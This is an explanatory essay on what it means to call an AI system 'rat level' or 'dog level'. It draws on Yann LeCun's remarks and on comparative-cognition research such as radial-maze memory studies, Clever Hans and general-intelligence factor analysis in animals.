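# Comparing the intelligence of animals and machines: from rat level to dog level and beyond

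## What would it mean to call a machine as intelligent as a rat or a dog?

Comparative cognition is the experimental study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and solve problems. A psychologist in this field might test whether a rat remembers which parts of a maze it has already emptied of food, or whether a dog can follow a pointing finger to a hidden treat. Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) instead use animals as yardsticks for machines, usually by making a level claim, which is a statement that a system is as intelligent as a typical member of some species. Calling a machine "rat level" or "dog level" is a level claim, and denying that a machine has reached rat level relies on the same idea.

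The claim that a machine is as intelligent as a rat or a dog is easy to understand but hard to check, because nobody can look up a rat's intelligence the way they can look up its weight. Before the claim can be true or false, the speaker has to decide which abilities count, how to measure them in both an animal and a machine, and what kind of scale the measurements lie on.

### The claim as Yann LeCun makes it

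In an interview that BBC News published in early July 2026, Yann LeCun said that there are no robots "nearly as good at understanding the physical world as a rat". LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until he left in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). SigmaLive, a Cypriot news site, reprinted the full BBC article as *The future of AI*.

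He was criticising large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. He told the BBC that they are not a path to human or even animal intelligence, because they cannot deal with data from the real world. He granted that they are extremely good at coding, mathematical problems and generating text, but he considers those problems well defined and predictable, unlike the physical world. To illustrate this, he held a pen upright on its tip and asked what would happen when he let go. A toddler knows that the pen will fall, and no human bothers to guess in which direction. According to the article, a language model might predict one particular direction, and would almost certainly be wrong.

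LeCun compares machines to different animals on different occasions. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports him saying at the RAISE Summit in Paris that same July that machines cannot do what a ten-year-old can, or even what a cat can. Columbia Engineering quotes a similar remark about housecats from his time at Meta. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he mentions both cats and rats and says that any house cat can plan very complex actions. He uses a dog in a Citi Newsroom report, where he points out that an AI system can pass the American bar exam but cannot load a dishwasher, a job a ten-year-old could learn in ten minutes. He concludes that something big is missing on the way to "even dog intelligence". He seems not to have mentioned animals in Seoul on 12 October 2026. A Chinese report of that appearance, 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), describes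 a comparison with teenagers, who learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has yet built a fully self-driving car.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build the alternative he recommends. That stake is a reason to be careful in judging whether he is right, but it doesn't affect the puzzle about what he means.

### Four things a level claim can mean

Someone who calls a machine as intelligent as a rat may mean that it scores as well as a rat on tests. For example, researchers can put a rat in a maze with eight arms and a food pellet at the end of each, then count how often it returns to an arm it has already emptied. A machine can take the same test with a small robot or a simulated body. If it makes no more errors than the median rat, it is at rat level on this maze. That claim is clear but covers only one task. Researchers have run machines through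 animal tests, but a general claim of "rat level" must also specify which tests count and whether the machine has to match the rat on every one or only on average.

A different standard is whether a machine could live the animal's way of life as successfully as the animal does. A wild rat finds food, avoids cats and poison, keeps warm and raises young, all in places that weren't designed for it. A machine would match it by keeping itself running for months in a barn or a sewer. This standard is closer to what many people admire in animals, but it is hard to score, because a robot has no young to raise and could fail because of a poor battery rather than poor judgement. The standard also changes with the species. A pet dog's success depends largely on getting along with people, and a machine could do that well without being able to survive in a sewer.

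On the hardware reading, a machine is at rat level when it has as many artificial neurons or connections as a rat's brain has real ones, or carries out as many operations per second. This is attractive because one can check it without testing any behaviour, but that is also its weakness, since a neural network has as many connections before training, when it can do nothing useful, as it has afterwards. Comparisons of experience have the same strength and weakness. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported LeCun's argument that a small child learns more about the world just by looking around than the largest chatbot can learn from everything written on the internet. Part of that argument concerns the amount of information taken in, which does not by itself determine what the child or the chatbot can do.

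Finally, a level claim can mean that the machine has a certain place on a general scale. On this reading, intelligence is one quantity, of which rats have some, dogs perhaps a different amount and humans a great deal, as in the familiar picture of a line from mouse to Einstein. A test score is then only evidence of where the subject stands on the line. Most people probably understand "as smart as a dog" this way. This reading also assumes the most, since such a quantity must exist and both animals and machines must have it.

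The same machine can rank differently under the four readings. A wheeled robot might run the eight-arm maze without error, get stuck in the straw on its first night in a barn, and have ten times as many artificial connections as a rat has synapses. It would be at or above rat level by test score and by hardware, but far below it by way of life. Whether it would be above or below the rat on a general scale depends on how much weight the maze and the barn should get, which we can't work out from this description.

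LeCun's remarks do not fit neatly under any one of these readings. The rat remark is about robots and one ability. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, has the most careful version, which is that current AI does not come close to the intelligence of animals, "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". Other people tend to drop that restriction when they repeat the claim. The text of the Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) says that AI systems fall short of a laboratory rat "in one important respect", but the headline omits the qualifier and has LeCun betting on machines that "think like a rat".

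The dishwasher argument is odder, because no dog can load a dishwasher either, so failing at the job can't be enough to put a machine below a dog. The argument needs a further assumption, presumably that the same underlying ability lets a child learn the job in ten minutes and a dog learn its way around a new house, and that dogs have less of it than children and machines have less than either. This resembles the general-scale reading, but is limited to dealing with the physical world.

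LeCun himself is dismissive of a single scale for intelligence as a whole. He told Manyika that human intelligence is not general at all but very specialised, a collection of abilities that evolved because they helped the species survive, and that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. Rat intelligence should be specialised too. If so, "rat level" has no clear meaning on his own view unless the speaker specifies which ability is being compared.

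### Ability, performance and competence

Suppose someone says that a machine is as intelligent as a rat "at understanding the physical world". Nobody can observe understanding directly, so an observer has to infer it from many episodes of behavior, such as a rat turning left or a robot dropping a plate. Saying that an animal or machine has an ability is a claim about what it would do across a wide range of situations, most of which no one will ever test.

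LeCun has at least said what he thinks the ability consists in. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) records his definition of a world model: a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that will result. In symbols, if s(t) is the state at time t and a(t) the action, the model is a function F with

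s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t)).

An animal or machine with such a function can plan by choosing a target state and searching for a sequence of actions that, according to F, leads there. "Rat level" could then mean that a machine predicts at least as well as a rat in the kinds of situation rats deal with. This definition is clearer, but a tester must still infer the rat's F from behaviour alone, because nobody can read it directly from the rat's head.

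Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does in a test, from competence, which is the ability the tester hopes to reveal. A rat that knows a maze may sit in the start box because it has just eaten, so its performance understates its competence. Performance can also overstate competence, as when a language model is tested only on common questions. LeCun described to Manyika how developers tune models on such questions, and how a model that looked amazingly smart can then miss a basic notion because a question comes in a version that its training did not cover.

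A mismatch in either direction makes a test result ambiguous, as the falling pen shows. A chatbot might write that the pen will fall and that nobody can foresee the direction, which is the toddler's answer in words. The same chatbot, controlling a robot arm, might set a glass down half over the edge of a table. A rat could never write the sentence, but it may cross a narrow beam without slipping. It is unclear which of these performances bears on physical understanding.

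That is a question about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. Psychologists use "construct" to mean an ability or trait that they infer and cannot observe. If a test is valid, subjects who do well on it should tend to do well on other tests of the same ability. Their scores should fall when the tester makes the ability harder to use, and should not depend much on unrelated things, such as eyesight or a liking for the reward.

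According to French Tech Journal, LeCun said that the V-JEPA models at his laboratory, AMI Labs, which learn from video, can flag physically impossible events. A model might do this because it has some physical understanding, or merely because nothing in its training videos looked like the event. To tell which, a tester could make pairs of clips that look equally strange, only one of which breaks a physical law, and see whether the model flags just that one. Even if it did, it would not have shown that it can predict the results of its own actions, which is what a world model does by LeCun's definition.

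### Order and distance

The phrases "not nearly as good" and "don't come close" imply that the rat is far ahead, not just ahead. Whether a set of scores can support such a claim depends on the kind of scale the scores form.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that the second runner was slower than the winner, but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86.

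In an invented test, two animals and a machine each open a puzzle box. One tester records how long each subject takes. Another uses the same times to record how many boxes each subject would open in a minute at that speed.

| Subject | Seconds per box | Boxes per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Animal A | 60 | 1 |
| Machine | 20 | 3 |
| Animal B | 10 | 6 |

Both testers rank animal B first, the machine second and animal A last. Neither has made a mistake, but they disagree about the gaps because they use different units. Measured in seconds, the machine has covered 40 of the 50 that separate the two animals, which puts it 80 per cent of the way from A to B. Measured in boxes per minute, it has covered 2 of 5, or 40 per cent, which puts it closer to A.

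Seconds are a good unit of time, but nothing in the experiment shows that equal steps in time are equal steps in the ability to open puzzle boxes. The same is true of boxes per minute. An ordinal scale allows any rescaling that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only those that also keep the proportions between gaps, which have the form y = ax + b with a greater than zero, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

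Some claims about a machine's level therefore need much less support than others. "At least as good as a typical rat at opening this box" requires only that scores rank performance from worse to better. "Nearly as good as a rat" and "halfway from rat to dog" require that the size of the difference between scores reflect the size of the difference in ability. Someone has to show that it does, because raw scores from an animal test don't guarantee it.

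### Judging a system nobody has used before

Claims that a machine has reached an animal's level of intelligence are most tempting when the system is new and unfamiliar. Calling it "about as smart as a dog" seems to let people draw on what they already know about dogs. This works fairly well for actual dogs because their abilities occur in familiar combinations. A dog that can learn to fetch can almost certainly also walk around a hole in the ground. Machines' abilities don't occur in the same combinations. The system in LeCun's example passes the bar exam but cannot load a dishwasher, which nobody would have predicted from knowing lawyers.

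AMI Labs hopes its own model will be in use in 2027, at first in industry. A factory manager who hears that such a system has reached rat level would first have to ask in which sense. At Brown, LeCun warned that a system might be dangerous if it acts without being able to predict the consequences. The manager would want to know whether this system can predict that a stack of crates will topple if it pulls out the bottom one, which neither a perfect maze score nor a count of artificial neurons would show.

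## Which is more intelligent, a rat or a dog?

If "rat level" and "dog level" are points on one scale of intelligence, one animal must rank above the other. Rats have done better than dogs on one of the best-known memory tests in comparative cognition. But most people would rank dogs higher, because dogs herd sheep, learn the names of toys and lead blind people through traffic, and rats do none of this.

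### The eight-arm maze

The eight-arm maze mentioned earlier is called a radial maze, and David Olton and Robert Samuelson introduced it in 1976. Its arms extend from a raised platform "like spokes from a wheel", in the words of the encyclopedia entry *Olton, David (1943-1994)*. A hungry rat starts on the platform and can enter the arms in any order. Nobody refills the food cups during the trial, so the best it can do is enter each arm once.

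The usual score is the number of different arms among the first eight choices. A perfect rat scores 8. A rat that chose at random would average 8 × (1 − 0.344), or about 5.25, because the probability of missing a particular arm eight times running is (7/8)^8, or about 0.344. A student project on horses, *An Examination of Spatial Memory in Domestic Horses*, used the same baseline, and the horses mostly beat it. In Olton and Samuelson's experiment, about 87 per cent of the rats' first eight entries were to new arms, or about seven arms out of eight. Olton and two colleagues later built a maze with 17 arms, and the figure fell only to about 82 per cent.

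A rat can score high without remembering places. A rat that always took the next arm clockwise would score 8 while remembering only which arm it had just left, and a rat might also follow the smell of food or avoid its own scent trail. To test whether rats were avoiding their own trails, Olton and Samuelson rotated the maze after a rat had made several choices. According to Best and Thompson (1989), the rat avoided the places in the room where it had been, but not the arms it had walked on.

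Zoladek and Roberts (1978), in *The sensory basis of spatial memory in the rat*, went further by removing the rats' senses. They trained eight hungry rats, then blinded two, removed the sense of smell of two others, did both to another two and left two intact. In one of the last tests, they made each rat visit three arms by opening one door at a time, put it back in its home cage for a minute, and then returned it to the maze with all eight doors open. Rats that could see scored 7.8 out of 8, with or without a sense of smell. The blind rats scored 6.2, and those that could neither see nor smell scored 6.0. Random choice after three forced visits would give about 5.4. Two rats per group is very few, but the gap is wide and agrees with Olton and Samuelson's results. Rats in this maze mostly find their way by seeing the room around them.

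### What a rat remembers after three days

Forcing the first visits also stops the clockwise trick from working, because the experimenter picks the arms at random. And it lets the experimenter take the rat away for any length of time after it has visited four arms, then put it back with all the doors open to see whether it goes to the four arms that still hold food.

Rats' memory for places is fairly robust. In *Retroactive inhibition in rat spatial memory*, Roberts (1981) took rats to other mazes in other rooms during the delay. One or two extra mazes did not disturb their memory of the first, but three did. Beatty and Shavalia (1980) found that rats did about as well after four hours as after four minutes, but got worse after eight hours and were no better than chance after 24. From that result, it was reasonable at the time to conclude that a rat's memory for places lasts less than a day.

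Crystal and Babb suspected in 2008 that the rats had mistaken the test after 24 hours for a new trial, in which every arm would be full again, because laboratories usually run one trial a day. When they left 48 hours between trials, their rats beat chance after a 25-hour delay. In *Rats show up to 72 h of significant retention for spatial memory*, Tanaka and Taniuchi (2024) lengthened both intervals further. They took ten male rats from an earlier radial-maze experiment, retrained them for 20 days, and then increased the delay from one hour to 24, 48 and finally 72 hours. By the 72-hour stage, they left six days between trials.

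In the last part of the experiment, each rat got only four choices after the delay. On average, about 88 per cent of those choices were correct after one hour, 71 per cent after 24 hours, 64 per cent after 48 and 58 per cent after 72. Tanaka and Taniuchi compare these figures with a chance level of 41.38 per cent, or 1 − (7/8)^4, the expected score of an animal that chooses at random every time and may walk back into an arm it has just left. Rats rarely do that, and one that had completely forgotten the first visits but avoided repeating itself during the test would get 50 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean at 72 hours runs from 51 to 66, so that result is only just above this stricter chance level.

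In an earlier phase of the same experiment, the rats could keep choosing arms until they had found all the food. After a few trials with a 48-hour delay, they needed about seven choices, which is roughly what an animal needs if it remembers nothing from two days before and simply avoids repeating itself. Tanaka and Taniuchi then doubled the food in each arm from 10 pellets to 20 and ended the test after four choices, and the rats' memory over the same delay was again above chance. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear which one mattered. Either way, the rats could evidently remember but had stopped making the effort, so their earlier performance understated their competence.

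Smell doesn't explain the scores. In a separate test, four random arms held food and the rats had no earlier visit to remember. Of their first four choices, 48 per cent were arms with food, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the rats were using their own scent marks, they should also have avoided arms they had entered on the previous trial, but they didn't.

### Dogs in the same maze

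Krista Macpherson and William Roberts, who had also worked on the rat experiments described above, built a radial maze for dogs that was 4.6 metres across, according to Macpherson's 2008 thesis, *Tests of Spatial Memory in Domestic Dogs*. In one experiment, the dogs chose freely among eight arms with food, and over repeated trials they needed fewer visits to clear them all. In another, they had to visit four random arms and then find food in either the other four or the same four again. Like rats, they did better when the food was in the arms they had not yet visited. When there were four arms, holding zero, one, three and six pieces of food, the dogs learned to go to the larger amounts first.

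So the dogs could do the task, but not well. Macpherson and Roberts published these experiments in 2010. In *Time, Number, Space, and the Domestic Dog*, Macpherson (2018) calls the dogs' memory capacity "surprisingly low" compared with that of rats and pigeons on a similar task. Beatty and Shavalia had tested the rats thirty years before the dog experiments.

Craig and colleagues got better results from dogs in 2012 with a maze of similar size and construction. They made each dog visit seven arms one at a time, then let it choose between the one arm it hadn't visited and one it had. The dogs chose correctly on 83.8 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. If a dog guesses whenever it doesn't remember, the dogs remembered on about 68 per cent of trials. They also remembered arms from the beginning of the list better than those from the middle. Kesner, Measom and colleagues had found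 the same tendency in rats, which also remember the last arms well (*Serial-position curves in rats*, 1984). Macpherson judges that even Craig's dogs did worse than rats usually do. The most favourable report, *Spatial Learning versus Intramaze Cues in a Chihuahua Using Radial Maze Learning*, appeared in a student journal and describes a single dog that behaved much like the rats.

### Do rats remember places better?

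The rat and dog experiments don't establish that rats have a better memory for places than dogs. The main obstacle to such comparisons, which the psychologist M. E. Bitterman described in 1965, is that two species may score differently without differing in the ability tested. Their scores can also depend on what he called contextual variables, such as differences in senses, movement, hunger or the appeal of the reward. The rat and dog experiments differ in nearly all of these.

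One possible explanation is the size of the maze. Tanaka and Taniuchi's rat maze was 184 centimetres across, about nine times the length of a rat without its tail. The dog maze was wider, but only four or five times the length of a collie, which is about a metre long. A wrong choice therefore meant less extra walking for a dog, relative to its size, and so gave it less reason to remember. Macpherson later tested a similar idea outside the maze by hiding cheese under flowerpots in the four corners of a room, and then under pots spread 12 metres apart in a field. The two collies that took both versions did about equally well in each. This result doesn't support the explanation, though a test of two dogs is weak evidence.

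Sight may matter more. Tanaka and Taniuchi's maze had walls only 2.5 centimetres high, so the rats could clearly see the curtains, shelf and sink around it. Macpherson and Roberts used an enclosed maze, which they often moved between sessions for practical reasons, so the dogs had less chance to get to know their surroundings. Craig's maze stayed in one place, and Macpherson suggests that this might be why the dogs in it did better. I think most readers would find that easy to believe, given how badly blind rats do on the task.

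Hunger and reward also differed. Zoladek and Roberts kept their rats at 85 per cent of normal weight, while dogs in this kind of research are usually pets fed at home. Even among rats, the size of the reward can change the result. Tanaka and Taniuchi cite an experiment in which rats could recognise a place a day later if they had eaten three pellets there, but not if they had eaten one.

Experience also complicates the comparison. Tanaka and Taniuchi's rats were about 19 months old by the 72-hour test and had spent much of their lives on radial mazes. Laboratory rats are also nearly identical in type and upbringing, whereas pet dogs differ in breed, temperament and training. The six pets Macpherson tested on the flowerpot task varied a lot. In that task, one corner was correct on every trial and another correct corner changed from trial to trial. After a one-minute delay, the dogs included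 the changing corner in their first two choices 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They did no better with the constant corner, which should have been easier.

Dogs do better on other tests. In *The Canine Sand Maze*, Salvin, McGreevy and colleagues (2011) buried a reward in a circular pool of sand 4.5 metres across. After a 90-minute break, both young and old dogs spent more time searching the correct quarter. Dogs can also find their way to a known place by a new route, even when blindfolded, though they make some errors.

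Most of these differences favour the rats, but that does not prove that they caused the gap. Bitterman's remedy was to vary the suspected conditions systematically. If dogs stayed behind rats whether hungry or fed, in large and small mazes, and after ten trials or a thousand, a difference in memory would be the best explanation. The dog researchers instead compared their dogs' scores with published scores for rats. Their results support the claim that rats do better in radial mazes as laboratories have so far run them. Rats may well remember places better too, but testing that requires an experiment of the kind Bitterman proposed.

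### Tasks on which the order changes

The radial maze tests memory for places, and the odour span task tests memory for smells in much the same way. The experimenter presents a scented container with food in it, then adds a container with a new scent on each trial and puts the food only in the new one. To keep choosing correctly, the animal has to remember every scent it has met so far in the session. April, Bruce and Galizio reported in *The magic number 70* (2013) that rats still performed above chance with dozens of odours to remember. Krichbaum and colleagues found in *Odor span task in dogs* (2020) that dogs could also do the task with dozens. These results show no clear gap between rats and dogs like the one in the maze, although the experiments again took place in different laboratories.

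Tests of whether an animal can follow a pointing finger favour dogs. A person hides food under one of two cups, points at it and lets the animal choose. Dogs of all ages can use pointing, head turns and gaze to find the food, and Macpherson cites a review that ranks them above a great many other species at this task. Rats have no established record on it. A rat would probably do badly, but the failure would be hard to interpret, because a person's arm is enormous and far away from a rat's point of view, and few laboratory rats have any reason to watch people's hands.

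Object permanence is the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Jean Piaget studied it in infants, and others adapted his tasks for animals. In their review *In what sense are dogs special?*, Lea and Osthaus (2018) find no doubt that dogs keep searching for an object they have seen disappear. Dogs do less well when the object moves while hidden, for complicated reasons.

In reversal learning, the experimenter rewards one of two options until the animal reliably chooses it, then switches the reward to the other, and repeats the switch many times. Rats typically make fewer errors with each reversal, as though they learn that the rule changes. Dogs can learn reversals too, but Lea and Osthaus describe how dogs tend to perseverate when the opening in a barrier moves, meaning that they keep taking the path that used to work. This suggests dogs might find reversals hard, though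 walking round a barrier is a different task.

| Task | Rats | Dogs | Like-for-like study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial maze, free choice | About 7 new arms in the first 8 choices | Improve with practice; researchers judge them worse than rats | No; dog scores set beside published rat scores |
| Radial maze after forced visits | Above chance after 72 hours | 83.8% correct between two arms after seven visits | No; delays and choices differ |
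| Odour span | Above chance with dozens of odours | Above chance with dozens of odours | Similar procedure, separate laboratories |
| Following human pointing | No established result | Above chance | None |
| Object permanence | No comparable series of tests | Good if the move is visible, disputed if it is hidden | None |
| Repeated reversals | Fewer errors with each reversal | Learn reversals; perseverate on detours | None |

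This table doesn't give a single ranking of the two species. Someone could put either one first by choosing the weights, giving a large weight to pointing to favor the dog or to mazes to favor the rat. A general factor shared by animals' scores on different tasks might fix the weights, but whether one exists is a separate question.

### How a dog can fail a test it understands

In the hidden-movement version of the object permanence task, an experimenter puts a toy into a small container while a dog watches, then moves the container behind a screen, leaves the toy there, and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that keeps track of the toy should look behind the screen. Many dogs look elsewhere, which seems to show that they cannot work out what happened.

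Müller and colleagues tested that conclusion with a control, which Lea and Osthaus describe. They added the container to the visible version of the task, which dogs normally pass, and the dogs' scores dropped too. The toy's movement was fully visible, so the drop can't have come from an inability to infer hidden movement. The moving container seems to have distracted the dogs. The original result was therefore at least partly a false negative, in which an animal fails for some reason other than lack of ability. A good way to detect a false negative is to add the suspected cause of failure to a task the animal can already do.

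Another way is to change the apparatus. Miller and colleagues put a box at each end of a beam, hid food in one box, and turned the beam while the dog watched, so no separate container went back and forth. Dogs searched the correct box, some even after a delay, and Miller and colleagues took this as evidence that the dogs had the hidden food in mind.

The container can also make dogs look more capable than they are. Collier-Baker, Davis and Suddendorf found in 2004 that dogs succeeded in the hidden-movement task only when the container ended up next to the right hiding place. A dog that goes to whichever box is beside the container will often find the toy without inferring anything. Most later researchers have accepted this kind of explanation, and Lea and Osthaus consider the question less settled than early claims about dogs implied.

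### Clever Hans and the opposite mistake

A horse named Hans is the famous case of a false positive, in which an animal passes a test without having the ability being tested. In Berlin in the early 1900s, his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, showed him to audiences, and Hans appeared to add, read and tell the time by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans was right nearly every time when the questioner knew the answer, but less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question and relaxed, with a tiny movement of the head, when the tapping reached the right number. Hans was watching for that movement, which von Osten didn't know he was making.

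This was a real and impressive ability, but it was not arithmetic. The standard precaution is to use a tester who doesn't know the answer or whom the animal can't see. Tanaka and Taniuchi worked the doors of their maze from behind a screen. The precaution matters more with dogs than with rats because dogs are so good at reading people. When Macpherson's own two collies took the flowerpot test, other people ran the indoor trials. Outdoors, where she couldn't get out of sight, she stood ten metres away in dark sunglasses and looked down at a clipboard. She also hid extra cheese under every platform so that the dogs couldn't find the answer by smell.

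A decade before Pfungst, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule for such cases, known as Morgan's canon. It says that one should not explain an action by a higher mental process if a lower one can account for it. His terrier Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to put his head through the railings to look at the road, and one day Morgan saw him push up the latch by chance. It took Tony many more tries to do it smoothly. Visitors who had not seen this took the trick for insight into how latches work.

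Morgan's canon is useful for finding tests to run. Using it to decide what to believe has a drawback, because someone who always prefers the lower explanation will less often credit animals with abilities they lack, but will more often miss abilities they have. The lower explanation is also not always more likely. A rat could in principle have learned a separate habit for every order of arms in the radial maze, but memory for places explains more with fewer assumptions. Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

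Transfer tests can provide such evidence. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, explain them with a task called matching to sample. An animal sees a circle or a line in the middle of a display, with a circle on one side and a line on the other, and gets food for choosing the side shape that matches the middle one. It could learn the general rule "choose the same one", or it could memorize the four possible displays and whether to choose left or right for each.

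Both animals would do equally well until the experimenter replaced the shapes with something new, such as red and green. The animal that learned the rule should then do as well as before, while the one that memorised pictures would have to learn the task almost from the beginning. The new items must also look new to the animal. In one experiment, pigeons that had learned with red and green did well with yellow and blue, but pigeons tend to see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green. Clear passes are also rarer than researchers would like. If an animal needs 500 trials to learn the first task and 50 to learn the second, most people would say it had learned the rule. Colombo and Scarf ask what we should conclude if it needs 100.

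### Macphail's hypothesis

Difficulties of this kind led the British psychologist Euan Macphail to propose in the 1980s that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. On this view, a rat, a dog, a pigeon and a goldfish are equally intelligent, and their different scores come from contextual variables. He meant this as a null hypothesis, which scientists should keep until somebody shows a difference that contextual variables can't explain.

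The history of research on pigeons gives this idea some support, absurd as it sounds. Early experiments suggested that monkeys could learn the general matching rule and pigeons could not. Then researchers made pigeons peck the middle shape 20 times before the other two appeared, which made it hard for the birds to treat the display as a single picture. They also trained the birds with three shapes instead of two, which raised the number of possible displays from four to 12 and made them harder to memorize. Colombo and Scarf report that, after both changes, the pigeons did as well as monkeys with new items and even failed on the same kinds of new item.

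Macphail himself worried that no complete list of contextual variables exists. Someone can explain away any difference between species by suggesting another condition that the experimenter failed to match, so no result could ever refute the hypothesis. Colombo and Scarf reply that some of these explanations are better than others. It is reasonable to blame an apparatus that keeps an animal from seeing the stimulus properly, but usually not a slight difference in the size of the pictures.

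Other birds provide some of the best evidence against Macphail. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (Wright, Magnotti and colleagues, 2017) tested whether magpies could judge if two pictures were the same or different, and compared them with nutcrackers, monkeys and pigeons. After training with only eight pictures, the magpies and nutcrackers did better with new pictures than the monkeys and pigeons. With 128 training pictures, the magpies, nutcrackers and monkeys did as well with new pictures as with old ones, but the pigeons needed still more training pictures. This is close to what Bitterman asked for, because the study varied the number of training pictures, which obviously matters, and the species still differed. The results also make it harder to rank mammals above birds.

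Colombo and Scarf accept half of the hypothesis. They find no difference in kind among the animals they review, since each can do the tasks under the right conditions. But they think species differ in degree, in how much an experimenter has to adjust those conditions. For example, a monkey learns the matching rule after touching the middle shape once, while a pigeon needs 20 pecks and an extra shape.

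This proposal is interesting, but it would be hard to turn into a scale. Adjustments have no common unit, and their number depends on where the experimenter starts. If the standard version of a task suits monkeys, other animals will appear to need more help. Olton designed the radial maze to resemble the tunnels of wild rats, according to Macpherson, and dogs needed a bigger maze and perhaps a better view. Macphail's more lasting contribution is to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a difference in scores between a rat and a dog is a difference in intelligence. They should first have tried to eliminate the difference by adjusting the task.

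### Are dogs special?

Lea and Osthaus think that the rat is the wrong animal to compare with a dog. Psychologists chose rats and pigeons because they were convenient, which doesn't make the comparison informative. Dogs belong to the order Carnivora, descend from pack hunters, and are domesticated. To find out whether dogs have unusual minds, Lea and Osthaus compare them with other species that share at least one of these features, especially wolves, cats, spotted hyenas, chimpanzees, dolphins, horses and pigeons.

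Lea and Osthaus conclude that dogs do not look exceptional. Dogs have an excellent sense of smell, but so do some other carnivorans and domestic animals. Dogs are rather poor at problems with objects. They can pull a string that leads straight to food, but they fail when several strings cross, whereas raccoons seem to solve string problems easily. In a large study with puzzle boxes, all three brown bears and six of eight river otters opened the box at least once in three tries, while none of three wolves did. The researchers didn't test domestic dogs, so the comparison relies on wolves, and only three of them. Lea and Osthaus explicitly decline to rank species on such results. They expect species to differ in ways that fit their ancestry and way of life.

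Dogs are best known for their ability to follow human pointing, so the ManyDogs project, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment together, chose to replicate that first. *ManyDogs 1* (2023) reported results for 455 dogs at 20 sites. The experimenter pointed briefly at one of two cups, after either looking at the dog and saying its name or avoiding eye contact and clearing their throat. Dogs chose the correct cup more often than chance in both conditions, with no significant difference between them, and the pattern held across sites.

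But the dogs followed the point less often than earlier studies had suggested they would. The experimenters had pointed with the arm farther from the cup and lowered it before the dog could choose, and the project concluded that some styles of pointing work better than others. So even a modest claim such as "dog level at following a point" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies which arm is used, how long it points, and which dogs are tested.

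## Is there a general intelligence on which species can be ranked?

The order of rats and dogs depended on how much weight each task got. The weights would matter much less if animals that did well on one task tended to do well on all the others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed early in the twentieth century that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of that tendency. In people, g typically explains about 40 per cent of the variation in test performance, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review of the evidence in humans and other animals. In addition, g predicts success at school and at work better than narrower abilities do.

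A scale with "rat level" and "dog level" marked on it requires species to differ in general intelligence. Most of the research concerns a different question: whether some individuals within a species are generally cleverer than others.

### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a researcher gives a large group of rats two maze tasks and two smell tasks. For each pair of tasks, she works out the correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if rats that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. These are invented results:

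| | Radial maze | Water maze | Odour span | Odour discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial maze | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Water maze | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Odour span | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Odour discrimination | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, which psychologists call a positive manifold. The researcher now looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that captures the most variation among the rats. This sum is the first factor (strictly, the first principal component), and the variance it captures is the largest eigenvalue of the table. Finding it usually takes a computer, but when all the rows of a table of positive correlations have the same total, the best weights are equal and the largest eigenvalue is that total. Here every row adds up to 1.8. Each task contributes a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4, and the first factor explains 1.8 / 4,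 or 45 per cent, of it.

That sounds like a lot, but four completely unrelated tasks would still give 25 per cent, because any one task contains a quarter of the variance. If there are k tasks and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

share = r + (1 − r)/k.

The next factor in this example separates rats that are better at mazes from rats that are better at smells. It explains another 30 per cent, bringing the total to 75 per cent. The researcher may also "rotate" the two factors, replacing them with two new ones that together explain the same 75 per cent. One rotation gives a maze factor and a smell factor, each explaining 37.5 per cent. She can therefore report either a general ability with a secondary contrast or two largely separate abilities, and both fit the table equally well. Burkart and colleagues recommend unrotated factors for anyone looking for g, because rotation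 tends to spread a general factor among the others.

### Are some mice generally cleverer than others?

Mice are the best-studied case. Burkart and colleagues list a 2002 experiment by Galsworthy and others in which 40 mice took six tasks, including mazes, a detour problem and pulling a plug out of the way. The first factor explained 31 per cent of the variance. Matzel's group gave 56 mice five learning tasks in 2003 and got 38 per cent, and a 2008 experiment with 241 mice gave the same figure. But Locurto and colleagues found only 19.4 per cent in 60 mice and concluded that there was no g. Their analysis included measures of activity and stress, which would tend to lower the share. In later experiments with 47 and 51 mice, they found a general factor only after removing such measures.

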